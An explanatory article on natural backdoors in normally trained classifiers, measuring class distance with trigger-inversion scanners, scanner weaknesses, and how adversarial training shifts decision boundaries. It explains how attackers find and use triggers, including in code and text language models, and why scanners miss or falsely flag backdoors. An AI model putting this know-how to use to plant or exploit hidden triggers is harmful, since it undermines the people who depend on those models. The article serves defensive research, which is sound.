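# Adversarial training and its effect on class distances and natural backdoors

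## Natural backdoors in models that nobody has poisoned

A natural backdoor is a weakness in a machine-learning model trained normally on clean data. A small fixed pattern, added to almost any input of a given kind, makes the model return a particular wrong answer. Security researchers first studied backdoors as a form of sabotage, in which an attacker interferes with training so that a secret pattern controls the finished model. They later found that models nobody had tampered with respond to similar patterns. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to make its errors as large as possible. Researchers developed it to defend against a different weakness, but it also affects natural backdoors.

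Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Many models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into labelled regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The training pictures only loosely determine where this boundary lies. The classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, although a person would not recognise most of them as photographs.

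### How large is a change to a picture?

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, which turns the list of pixel changes into one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

The choice of norm can greatly affect the measured size of a change. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, adding 1 to each of 100 values and adding 100 to a single value both produce a change with an L1 norm of 100. The spread-out change has an L2 norm of 10 and an L∞ norm of 1, while the concentrated change measures 100 in both. Nobody would see the spread-out change, but the concentrated one would leave a coloured speck.

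### Adversarial examples and triggers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually within an L∞ or L2 limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is specific to that input, so an attacker who wants to fool a classifier on a stream of video has to compute a new one for each frame.

A trigger is a pattern that works on many inputs without any new computation. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the simplest kind, a patch, as

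x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x is the original picture, δ is the pattern, m is a mask of the same shape as the picture, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, where it is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The mask and the pattern stay the same from picture to picture. The share of pictures that end up in the intended class is the attack success rate.

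*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-dimensional toy case to show what such a pattern does geometrically. Each input has only three values, x, y and z, and the trigger overwrites z with a fixed number, so every stamped input lands on the same flat plane. If the model gives the target label everywhere on that plane, the trigger works on every input. Few real triggers succeed every time, but the toy case shows how triggers differ from adversarial examples. A trigger's success depends on how the model labels the region where stamped inputs gather, which may be far from any of the originals.

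A universal adversarial perturbation is an intermediate case. It is a single faint change, within an L∞ limit, that makes a model misclassify many inputs. It usually isn't designed to produce a particular wrong class, whereas a trigger is designed to produce the target class and can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

### Injected and natural backdoors

To inject a backdoor, an attacker typically stamps a patch on some training pictures and labels them as the target class. The model learns to treat the patch as strong evidence of that class. A driving system with such a backdoor might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain sticker is on it, and behave normally otherwise.

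An attacker can exploit a poisoned model without knowing the original trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) produced several working alternative triggers from a poisoned classifier, with a human guiding the search but without the original trigger or the training data. An attacker can run the same kind of search on a model that nobody has poisoned, and it often succeeds.

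Tao, Wang and colleagues set four conditions for a weakness to count as a backdoor. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the target label, the same transformation must work on most of the samples it is meant for, and a person must still recognise the picture's original subject after the trigger is stamped on it. The last condition rules out pasting a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog, but it allows visible triggers. Adversarial examples are usually held to the much stricter requirement that the change be invisible. The four conditions apply whatever the origin of the weakness, so they cover natural backdoors as well as those injected by tampering with the data or the training.

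Backdoors, whether natural or planted, also differ in which classes they affect. A universal trigger sends samples of every class to the target class, while a label-specific trigger only has to work on samples of one class, called the victim class. In a standard VGG16 network, an older and widely used design, Tao, Wang and colleagues found a natural universal trigger of about 22 by 22 pixels that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. In this respect the clean model was easier to attack than the deliberately poisoned model they compared it with, whose trigger measured about 48 by 48 pixels, roughly five times the area.

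### Turtles, birds, dogs and cats

Label-specific triggers can be used to measure how far apart two classes are for a given model. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from largely the same group, did this for a normally trained ImageNet classifier from the public Keras collection. It used Neural Cleanse, which searches by optimisation for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images of the victim class as the target class.

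The search found a pattern of size 615 that turns turtles into birds. The size is an L1 measure summed over the three colour channels, so 615 corresponds to about 205 pixels, a patch of roughly 14 by 14 that covers about 0.4% of the picture. The smallest pattern found for turning dogs into cats had size 1,058, or a patch of about 19 by 19. Over 90% of the victim samples changed class when Tao, Liu and colleagues stamped the patterns on them.

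| Victim and target class | Size of trigger | Approximate patch | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle to bird | 615 | 14 × 14 pixels | 0.4% |
| Dog to cat | 1,058 | 19 × 19 pixels | 0.7% |

The dog and cat pair needed a larger change than the turtle and bird pair, although most people would find a dog and a cat more alike and expect the opposite. The patterns did not help explain this, since people could see no part of a bird or a cat in them. A few class pairs in one model cannot establish how common such reversals are, but they show that a model can accurately distinguish two classes in ordinary photographs and still confuse them when a small, meaningless pattern is added.

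### Where natural backdoors come from

Tao, Liu and colleagues name two causes of natural backdoors. One is that some classes really are similar. Dogs and cats share so much that a small patch may be enough to change the model's prediction from one to the other, and no training method will make the two classes very different. The other is that the model has learned strong low-level features, such as a local texture or a combination of colours, that happen to occur with a class in the training data. A patch with a high concentration of such a feature can then outweigh the rest of the picture.

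Both seem to be at work in another of their models, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Of all 90 ordered pairs of classes, cat to dog needed the smallest trigger on average, with a size of 32. That is what similarity would predict. But frog to bird needed only 33, which is well within the scatter of the measurements, and it is hard to see what a frog has in common with a bird. (CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller than ImageNet ones, so these sizes do not compare with 615 and 1,058.)

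The low-level features probably come from the data more than from the details of training. Tao, Wang and colleagues tested this by building triggers against three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs and trying them on other networks trained on the same images. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also retrained one network with other batch sizes, learning rates and optimisers. Smaller batches lowered the triggers' success rate by around 20 percentage points, but at least about half of the samples still changed class. Networks from the same design family shared more triggers than unrelated ones, so architecture also plays some part. All the networks were convolutional and so look for local patterns in much the same way, which means the experiment cannot fully separate the influence of the images from that of the shared design.

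In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied language models for program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They found that natural backdoors were widespread in these models too, and traced them in part to biased training data, in which, for example, a variable name happens to go with one label. Changes to the training procedure made little difference. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on hidden backdoors, illustrates the same mechanism with a simpler example, in which a model whose training images always show cows on grass may come to rely on the grass.

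Chen and colleagues go further and include this origin in their definition. They distinguish a natural trigger from a universal adversarial perturbation because the trigger reflects a regularity in ordinary data, which the search only uncovers. This distinction is persuasive when the trigger is a variable name. It is less clearly true of a 14-by-14 patch of optimised pixels, which does not occur in any photograph, and for images there is no sharp boundary between the two ideas.

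### Why they matter

An attacker can use a natural backdoor without access to the training data. In the threat model of Tao, Wang and colleagues, the attacker needs only a copy of the trained model and a few sample inputs. Many models are free to download. Chen and colleagues point out that when a model is available only as a service, an attacker can train a substitute on its answers and search the substitute for triggers. Ordinary users may also set off a natural backdoor by accident if their input contains a trigger word or name.

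Tao, Wang and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found at least one natural backdoor in each, 315 in all. One language model reversed its classification of 90% of the film reviews in two test collections when the word "tomatoes" appeared in them. The total of 315 depends on a broad definition of a trigger. For example, it includes "composite" triggers, which fill half of the picture with an image of something else, and nearly every model unsurprisingly fails on those. Plain patches are better evidence, because universal patches succeeded on more than 75% of the test pictures for each of 20 CIFAR-10 models, and on 88% on average.

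It is less settled whether natural backdoors are as dangerous as injected ones. Tao, Wang and colleagues argue that they are, because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers in code models were weaker than injected ones but still a threat. The natural triggers were also harder to detect, because inputs that contain them are, to the model, much like clean inputs.

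Natural backdoors also make injected ones harder to find. A backdoor scanner is a program that judges whether somebody has poisoned a finished model. Many scanners look for a suspiciously small trigger, because an attacker wants to be inconspicuous. But if clean models have triggers that are just as small, the scanner cannot use size to tell them from poisoned models. Tao, Liu and colleagues compared their clean ImageNet model with three poisoned ones and could not tell the natural from the injected triggers by size. In the second round of the TrojAI competition, many teams reported large numbers of clean models as poisoned for this reason. Natural backdoors are also harder to remove, because a common remedy for a poisoned model is further training on clean data, which can hardly remove a backdoor that the model learned from clean data.

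The effect of adversarial training on natural backdoors is not obvious in advance, because a trigger makes large changes to a few pixel values but only a modest change in total. A usual bound for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value move by 8 steps out of 255. The turtle-to-bird trigger can move the values it covers by up to 255 steps, about thirty times as far, so it lies well outside any such bound. But the total change, measured by the L1 norm, can be smaller than such a bound allows. Moving each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by 8 steps adds up to about 1.2 million, while moving 615 values by 255 steps each adds up to less than 160,000.

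Adversarial training uses small changes computed separately for each input, whereas the trigger of a natural backdoor is a larger, fixed pattern that works on a whole class. If natural backdoors come from fragile low-level features, and adversarial training makes a model stop relying on those features, triggers should need to be larger. But the training only covers small changes around each sample, and it cannot make similar classes, such as dogs and cats, less alike. Tao, Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does protect against natural backdoors, but only to a limited extent. Tao, Wang and colleagues at one point describe earlier work as showing little effect on backdoors, but report some benefit in their own tests.

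## How the distance between two classes is measured

The trigger sizes of 615 for turtle to bird and 1,058 for dog to cat are examples of what Tao, Liu and colleagues call class distance. They define the distance from class a to class b, for a given model, as

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E(‖T(x) − x‖)

where x is a sample of class a, T is a transformation that makes the model label samples of a as b, and E is the average over those samples. The class distance is therefore the size of the smallest trigger that turns a into b.

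The definition does not specify which transformations are allowed or how to measure their size. Tao, Liu and colleagues mostly use patches and take the L1 norm of the mask m as the size. This measures the masked area, so a fully masked pixel adds the same amount whether the pattern there differs slightly or completely from the picture underneath. Area would be meaningless for triggers that work like photo filters and alter every pixel, so for these they measure the change in the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values.

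### Why the distance depends on direction

The distance from a to b usually differs from the distance from b to a. The code for the paper prints the distances as a matrix, with a row for each source class and a column for each target class. In the normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet20 discussed earlier, turning cars into ships took a trigger of size 85 on average, while turning ships into cars took 47. Cars were harder to turn into other classes than aeroplanes were, with an average distance of 78 to the other nine classes, compared with 45 for aeroplanes.

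A one-dimensional example shows how the distance from class a to class b can differ from the distance from b to a. Suppose that ten samples of class a lie on a line at positions 0 to 9, ten samples of class b lie at 15 to 24, and the decision boundary is at 10. The smallest single shift that moves nine of the ten a samples across the boundary is slightly more than 9, while moving nine of the ten b samples the other way takes a shift of slightly more than 13. The distances differ because the boundary is closer to class a.

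### Class distance and margin

The same example shows how class distance differs from the margin, which is the distance from one sample to the nearest decision boundary. The class a sample at position 9 has a margin of only 1, and the average margin of class a is 5.5, but the class distance is about 9. The gap can be much wider in a space with thousands of dimensions, because each sample has its own shortest route to the boundary and no single shared pattern can follow all of these routes.

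If both measures use the same norm, a trigger must move every sample that it flips by at least that sample's margin. Large margins therefore guarantee a minimum class distance. But a model with large class distances can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because some of its samples may lie right next to the boundary.

Tao, Liu and colleagues' training method, MOTH (Model Orthogonalization), trains a model on triggers generated for pairs of classes. It raised the average class distance of a ResNet20 from 53.49 to 109.70, but they found the model no more robust than before to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard multi-step method of constructing adversarial examples.

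### Searching for the smallest trigger

The kind of search that Neural Cleanse carries out is known as trigger inversion. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, designed it to find backdoors that an attacker had planted. The search starts from a random mask m and a random pattern δ and stamps them on a set of clean pictures, using the patch formula given earlier. It then adjusts m and δ, while the model itself stays fixed, to minimise

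L(M(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

where M is the model, x′ is a stamped picture, t is the target class and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model confidently gives the label t. The first term pushes the search towards a trigger that works, and the second towards a trigger that covers little of the picture. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search can follow the gradient of the whole expression and shrink the mask gradually.

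The weight λ balances the two terms. Setting it too high shrinks the mask until the trigger stops working, while setting it too low leaves a working trigger larger than necessary. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still change class.

Neural Cleanse originally ran one search per target class and looked for a pattern that worked on samples of all the other classes. Tao, Liu and colleagues run a separate search for each ordered pair. They use the following protocol:

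- Draw 100 random samples of the victim class from the validation set.
- Run Neural Cleanse for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the samples, to find a trigger that turns at least 90% of them into the target class.
- Repeat the search three times for the same pair, and take the smallest trigger as the class distance.

The number of searches grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs. GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, has 43 classes, which give 1,806. For the larger models from the TrojAI competition, which had up to 45 classes, Tao, Liu and colleagues measured only 100 randomly chosen pairs per model. Even so, evaluating one model together with its hardened versions usually took days.

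The reported percentage increase in class distance for a method is the average of the percentage changes for all pairs of classes. This gives pairs that started close together more weight than comparing the overall averages would. In one case, the average distance rose from 60.67 to 121.64, an increase of 100.5%, but the reported figure is 107.60%.

### How stable is the result?

Tao, Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on a ResNet20 with 100 different sets of 100 samples. The average distance over all pairs was 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56. For individual pairs, the standard deviation ranged from about 2 to 7. A difference of one or two units between pairs therefore means little, but the difference between 85 and 47 for cars and ships is much larger than this variation.

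With 200 samples instead of 100, the average rose to 61.31. For a model that recognises house numbers, it rose from 69.25 to 73.43. A likely reason is that a larger set of pictures has fewer peculiarities that a pattern can exploit. The standard protocol therefore probably understates slightly how large a trigger has to be to work on the whole class.

The choice of search tool affects the measured distance far more than the choice of samples does. Tao, Liu and colleagues also measured one CIFAR-10 model with ABS, another backdoor scanner, and compared it with three further-trained versions: one retrained on a trigger found by Neural Cleanse, one trained with Neural Attention Distillation (a method for removing injected backdoors), and one trained with MOTH.

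| Version of the model | Distance by Neural Cleanse | Distance by ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 60.67 | 166.12 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 62.04 | 206.09 |
| Retrained on a Neural Cleanse trigger | 67.40 | 270.83 |
| MOTH | 121.64 | 490.25 |

ABS gives larger distances because it either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it alone, whereas Neural Cleanse can blend the pattern into the picture. Both tools rank the four versions in the same order, but the size of the differences between versions depends on the tool. For example, the average increase from Neural Attention Distillation was 4.35% with one tool and 42.97% with the other.

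MOTH trains models on triggers from a search much like Neural Cleanse, so the models could have learned to resist that search without becoming any harder to attack. The ABS results make this less likely, because they show a larger relative increase in class distance for MOTH than the Neural Cleanse results do, but the comparison covers only one model.

### The search gives an upper bound

The size of a working trigger is only an upper bound on the class distance, because a smaller trigger may exist. The search follows gradients from a random starting point and can get stuck before it finds the smallest trigger, so Tao, Liu and colleagues run it three times and keep the smallest result. Repeating the measurement with other samples does not remove this problem, because a search that regularly misses the smallest trigger can still give consistent results.

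Poisoned models offer a partial check on the search, since researchers know the size of the trigger that the attacker used. In all six poisoned models of Wang, Yao and colleagues, Neural Cleanse found a trigger smaller than the original. For a traffic sign model, it found a trigger of size 14.71, only slightly smaller than the original 16, but for a face recognition model called Trojan Square, it found one of size 311, compared with the original 3,481. (These sizes count each pixel once, not once per colour channel.) The search can find much smaller triggers than the one an attacker planted, but nobody knows the true minimum size even for these models.

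A search can also fail because it is designed for the wrong kind of trigger. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on reconstructing backdoor attacks from samples, shows with several attacks that scanning by trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the details of the attack are unknown. One of these attacks, WaNet, slightly warps the whole picture, so there is no patch to find. Reese and colleagues report the same difficulty for object detectors, where a search misses the backdoor if it cannot reproduce the trigger's precise form. A large class distance measured with patches is therefore weak evidence about how easily another transformation could turn one class into the other.

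Limiting the search time can loosen the bound further. Neural Cleanse took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, searching every ordered pair would take about nine months. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) give more search time to the labels where a small trigger is emerging quickly. This suits a scanner, which only needs to find the smallest triggers, but it gives poor distance estimates for the labels it searches less.

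### Are adversarially trained models harder to search?

Adversarially trained models usually show larger class distances. If adversarial training also made the search less effective, part of that increase would be an artefact of the measurement.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They tested backdoor scanners on normally and adversarially trained models. For each of five image datasets, they used 160 clean and 160 poisoned models, with eight kinds of attack. The figures below are average accuracies for attacks that send every class to one target.

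| Scanner | Normally trained models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 49.4% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% |

Most of the scanners were less accurate on adversarially trained models, and Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. But accuracy here measures whether a scanner's final verdict was right, not whether its search found the smallest trigger. A scanner can become less accurate because its search fails, or because adversarial training changes the sizes of the natural and injected triggers it compares.

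The MM-BD result suggests that failed trigger searches do not fully explain the scanners' loss of accuracy. MM-BD looks for an input that makes the model favour one class over the others by as much as possible, not for a trigger, yet it lost more accuracy than Neural Cleanse or K-Arm. The accuracy of ABS, which does search for triggers, hardly changed.

The triggers give some reason to trust the search. In an adversarially trained ImageNet model, Tao, Liu and colleagues found patterns that resembled parts of the target class, such as a cat's face, which would be unexpected if the search had got stuck. Poor searches may still inflate some of the measured distances. A more direct test would be to plant triggers of known size in adversarially trained models and compare them with what the search recovers. Measuring the same models with a second tool would also help, but the comparison with ABS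 did not include an adversarially trained model.

### From distances to a verdict

Neural Cleanse uses an outlier test to check whether the smallest trigger it finds is suspiciously small. It takes the median of the trigger sizes for all labels and calculates how far each size is from it. It then multiplies the median of these deviations by 1.4826 to get a measure of spread, which estimates the standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. A label's anomaly index is its deviation divided by this spread. Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

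The code for *Neural Cleanse* comes with an example, a poisoned traffic sign model. The median trigger size is 64.47 and the spread is 13.24. Label 33 has a trigger of size 16.12, so its anomaly index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

and the scanner correctly flags it. In this model, the test would flag any label with a trigger smaller than about 38.

A class that naturally lies close to others can cross this threshold without any attack, which produces the false alarms described earlier. In a poisoned face recognition model, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the scanner flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one. They did not consider this a serious problem, because those labels were more vulnerable than the rest and the user would benefit from a warning. But when the scanner is used to detect tampering, one such label is enough to make a clean model look poisoned. Small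 natural distances can also make the scanner miss an injected backdoor, because its trigger stands out less when several clean labels have triggers of similar size.

### Correcting for natural features in the scanner

One way to reduce these errors is to change the search rather than the model. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) proposed such a method in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They observe that a search for a trigger can use the ordinary features of the target class, such as the shape of a dog's face, as well as a planted backdoor. A clean class has only ordinary features, so a search that cannot use them should struggle on clean classes but still succeed on a poisoned one.

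The method, CSO for short, first identifies the ordinary features of each class from ten clean pictures. It learns a mask over the values in the network's last convolutional layer, so that the model can recognise the class from the features the mask keeps but not from the rest. CSO then adds to the trigger search a penalty that grows as the features of pictures stamped with the trigger become more similar to the masked features of the target class.

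Yang, Miller and Kesidis mathematically analyze a simplified linear classifier in which the weights of a clean class are a combination of its training samples. If the search is limited to directions at right angles to all those samples, the score of a clean class drops to exactly zero. The score of a poisoned class stays positive because part of its weights comes from pictures containing the trigger. In a real network the features of different classes overlap, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint.

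The evaluation used ten clean models per dataset, with five runs on each. The table shows how often the scanners classified these models as clean.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| GTSRB | 62% | 74% | 76% | 86% |
| TinyImageNet (40 classes) | 10% | 28% | 78% | 88% |

CSO consistently reduced the false positives of MM-BD, but the results for Neural Cleanse were less convincing. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a backdoor in 90% of the runs on clean models without CSO and in 72% with it. CSO improved the detection of real backdoors more clearly. For a faint patch blended into CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, detection rose from 82% to 100%. With only ten clean models per dataset, small differences mean little, and a drop from 72%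 to 70% corresponds to a single run.

Model Orthogonalization (MOTH) retrains a model to enlarge its class distances. Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) only changes how a scanner searches the model, so an attacker who searches without the CSO penalty can still find and use the model's natural backdoors.

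## How adversarial training moves the decision boundary

Standard training adjusts a model's weights until it labels the training samples correctly, with no explicit requirement on how far each sample must lie from the decision boundary. Adversarial training adds the requirement that the model should give the correct label for every input within a distance ε of each sample.

### The min-max objective

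Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this demand as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a sample with correct label y, L is the loss and E is the average over samples. S is the set of allowed changes, usually all changes δ with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The attacker's inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender's outer minimisation finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss for a sample is close to zero, no allowed change to it can fool the model.

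Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximate solution for each. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, one training step goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to each pixel value, so that the search starts at a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
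3. If any value is now more than 8 away from the original, set it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has taken seven such steps.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures, using the original labels.

Steps 1 to 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD), and step 3 is the projection. Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient because, under an L∞ bound, changing every pixel value by the full 8 counts as no larger a change than changing a single value by 8.

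Step 5 treats the changed pictures as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights and will be different after the update. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on the changed pictures fall steadily during training.

Mądry and colleagues also tested how reliable the inner search is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture. The searches ended at many different places, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do.

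### Training with a single step

Each PGD step requires another gradient computation, so training with N steps typically takes about N times as long as standard training. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. Researchers had largely dismissed it as a training method because models trained with it failed against PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a random start largely solves this problem. Their method picks a random point within the bound, takes one signed step of 1.25ε, clips the result to the bound and updates the weights. They compared several versions on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which is the same bound as before with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

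| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

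Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training, but in this comparison PGD training was almost five percentage points more robust. Reaching 45% accuracy under attack took 6 minutes with one step and 17 minutes with seven, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD code. Most of this speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up both methods, rather than from using a single step.

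The two results of 0.00% are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's accuracy under PGD attack suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training data. They attribute this to training examples that cover too little of the allowed region. A single step from the original picture changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the model never trains on anything in between. A step of 2ε also ends at the limit, wherever it starts. The model learns to handle these extreme changes but remains vulnerable to the rest.

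One remedy is to run PGD on a small batch of training pictures from time to time and stop training when the accuracy collapses. This partly rescued the two failed versions, which reached 39% and 40% accuracy under attack but only about 71% clean accuracy. Later one-step methods can still fail when the bound is large. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests one such method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At the largest of four noise levels, N-FGSM had 0.00% robust accuracy, while training with ten PGD steps still gave 4.13%.

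### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution, which shows how adversarial training changes the boundary. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier answers with the sign of w·x + b. The score y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to this score, and the attacker wants to make that term as negative as possible with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

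|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

There is always a δ that reaches this limit, so the worst-case score is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm that bounds the change:

| Bound on the change | Dual norm of the weights | The attacker's best change |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1, the sum of absolute weights | Moves every value by ε, against the sign of its weight |
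| L2 | L2, the Euclidean length | Moves straight towards the boundary, along w |
| L1 | L∞, the largest absolute weight | Puts the whole change on the value with the largest weight |

For a linear model under an L∞ bound, the attacker's best change is a single signed step of size ε from the original sample, so one-step training is exact. In a deep network, one-step training becomes unreliable when the loss curves too much within the bound.

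The distance from x to the boundary in the L^p norm is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, so the worst-case score is positive only if the sample is on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε away from it. Scaling up all the weights cannot make a negative worst-case score positive, because both of its terms grow by the same factor, so the boundary has to shift or turn.

The term ε‖w‖_q resembles common penalties on large weights, but it is part of the score inside the loss, so it has little effect on samples that already have a large worst-case score. The common penalties are usually added to the loss and apply equally however well the model performs.

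Training with an L∞ bound penalises the sum of the absolute weights. A trigger patch is closer to an L1 change, whose maximum effect depends only on the largest absolute weight, so we can't predict from the linear formula alone how much class distances should grow.

### How a weak feature loses its weight

Suppose each sample has two features with independent, normally distributed noise. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative because, for both, each class mean is one standard deviation from zero.

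The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The second feature needs the larger weight because its values are so small. Now let an attacker change each feature by up to ε = 0.2. The average sample of the positive class moves from (1, 0.1) to (0.8, −0.1). The first feature still points to the correct class, but the second now points to the wrong one. The worst-case score of this average sample is

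1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 − 0.2 × (1 + 10) = −0.2

so the classifier gets it wrong.

Adversarial training uses the changed samples, in which the second feature is misleading on average, so it reduces that feature's weight. The weight stops at zero because, if it became negative, the attacker would push the feature the other way. Each unit of positive weight on a feature adds the feature's class mean to the average score, and the attack subtracts ε. In this setting, any feature with a class mean smaller than ε therefore ends up with no weight. The first feature still adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per unit of weight, so the classifier keeps it.

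| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 10 | 1 and 0 |
| L∞ margin of the average sample | 0.18 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 44.4% | 78.8% |

Adversarial training turns the boundary by about 84 degrees, from a line that depends almost entirely on the second feature to one that does not depend on it. The average sample's margin becomes more than five times as large. But the second feature was informative, so the classifier loses 8 percentage points of clean accuracy without it.

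### Margins during training

In deep networks, researchers have to estimate margins by searching for the nearest boundary point. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues did this after every epoch of training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current input, steps to the boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. They mainly studied a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, and averaged the margins of 1,000 random pictures.

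With standard training, the average margin rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined for both training and test pictures, even in late epochs when the error rate was already low. For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, and the margin stayed much higher and declined only slightly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose a little, and the final L2 margin was nearly twice as large as with standard training. The PGD examples were bounded in the L∞ norm, so the benefit carried over to the L2 norm.

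Mickisch and colleagues could not explain why standard training brings the boundary closer to the data. They doubt that overfitting is the cause, because the margins shrank while the test error was still falling. A lack of capacity also seems unlikely, since the same networks had larger margins after adversarial training. Another possibility is that deep networks pick up weak features as training continues. This may shrink their margins as it does in the two-feature example, where a classifier that starts with the strong feature and gradually adds the weak one becomes more accurate, while the margin of its average sample falls from 1 to 0.18. The experiments did not test this explanation.

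The evidence is limited because DeepFool, like trigger inversion, gives only an upper bound, so the true margins may be smaller. Both datasets are also simple, and the paper mentions experiments on CIFAR-10 but omits their results.

Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified pictures lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that their margins shrink even during adversarial training. This is expected because the boundary has to reach a misclassified picture before the model can classify it correctly.

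### Updates that reduce some margins

An average margin can grow while many individual margins shrink. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore calculated how each sample's margin changes as training changes the weights. They call this rate of change the speed of the boundary and derive the formula

s = (∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q

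Here x̂ is the boundary point closest to the sample, φ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and θ′ is the direction the weights are moving. The numerator measures how quickly the update raises φ at the boundary point. The denominator converts this change in score into a distance, as ‖w‖_q does for a linear classifier. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the sample.

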